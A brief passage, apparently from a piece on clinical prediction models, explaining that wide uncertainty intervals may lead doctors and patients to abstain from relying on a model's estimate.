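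They also allow for abstention. If an interval ran from 8% to 89%, they would doubt that the model was precise enough to guide a decision, and they accept that a doctor and patient might then decide together not to use it.
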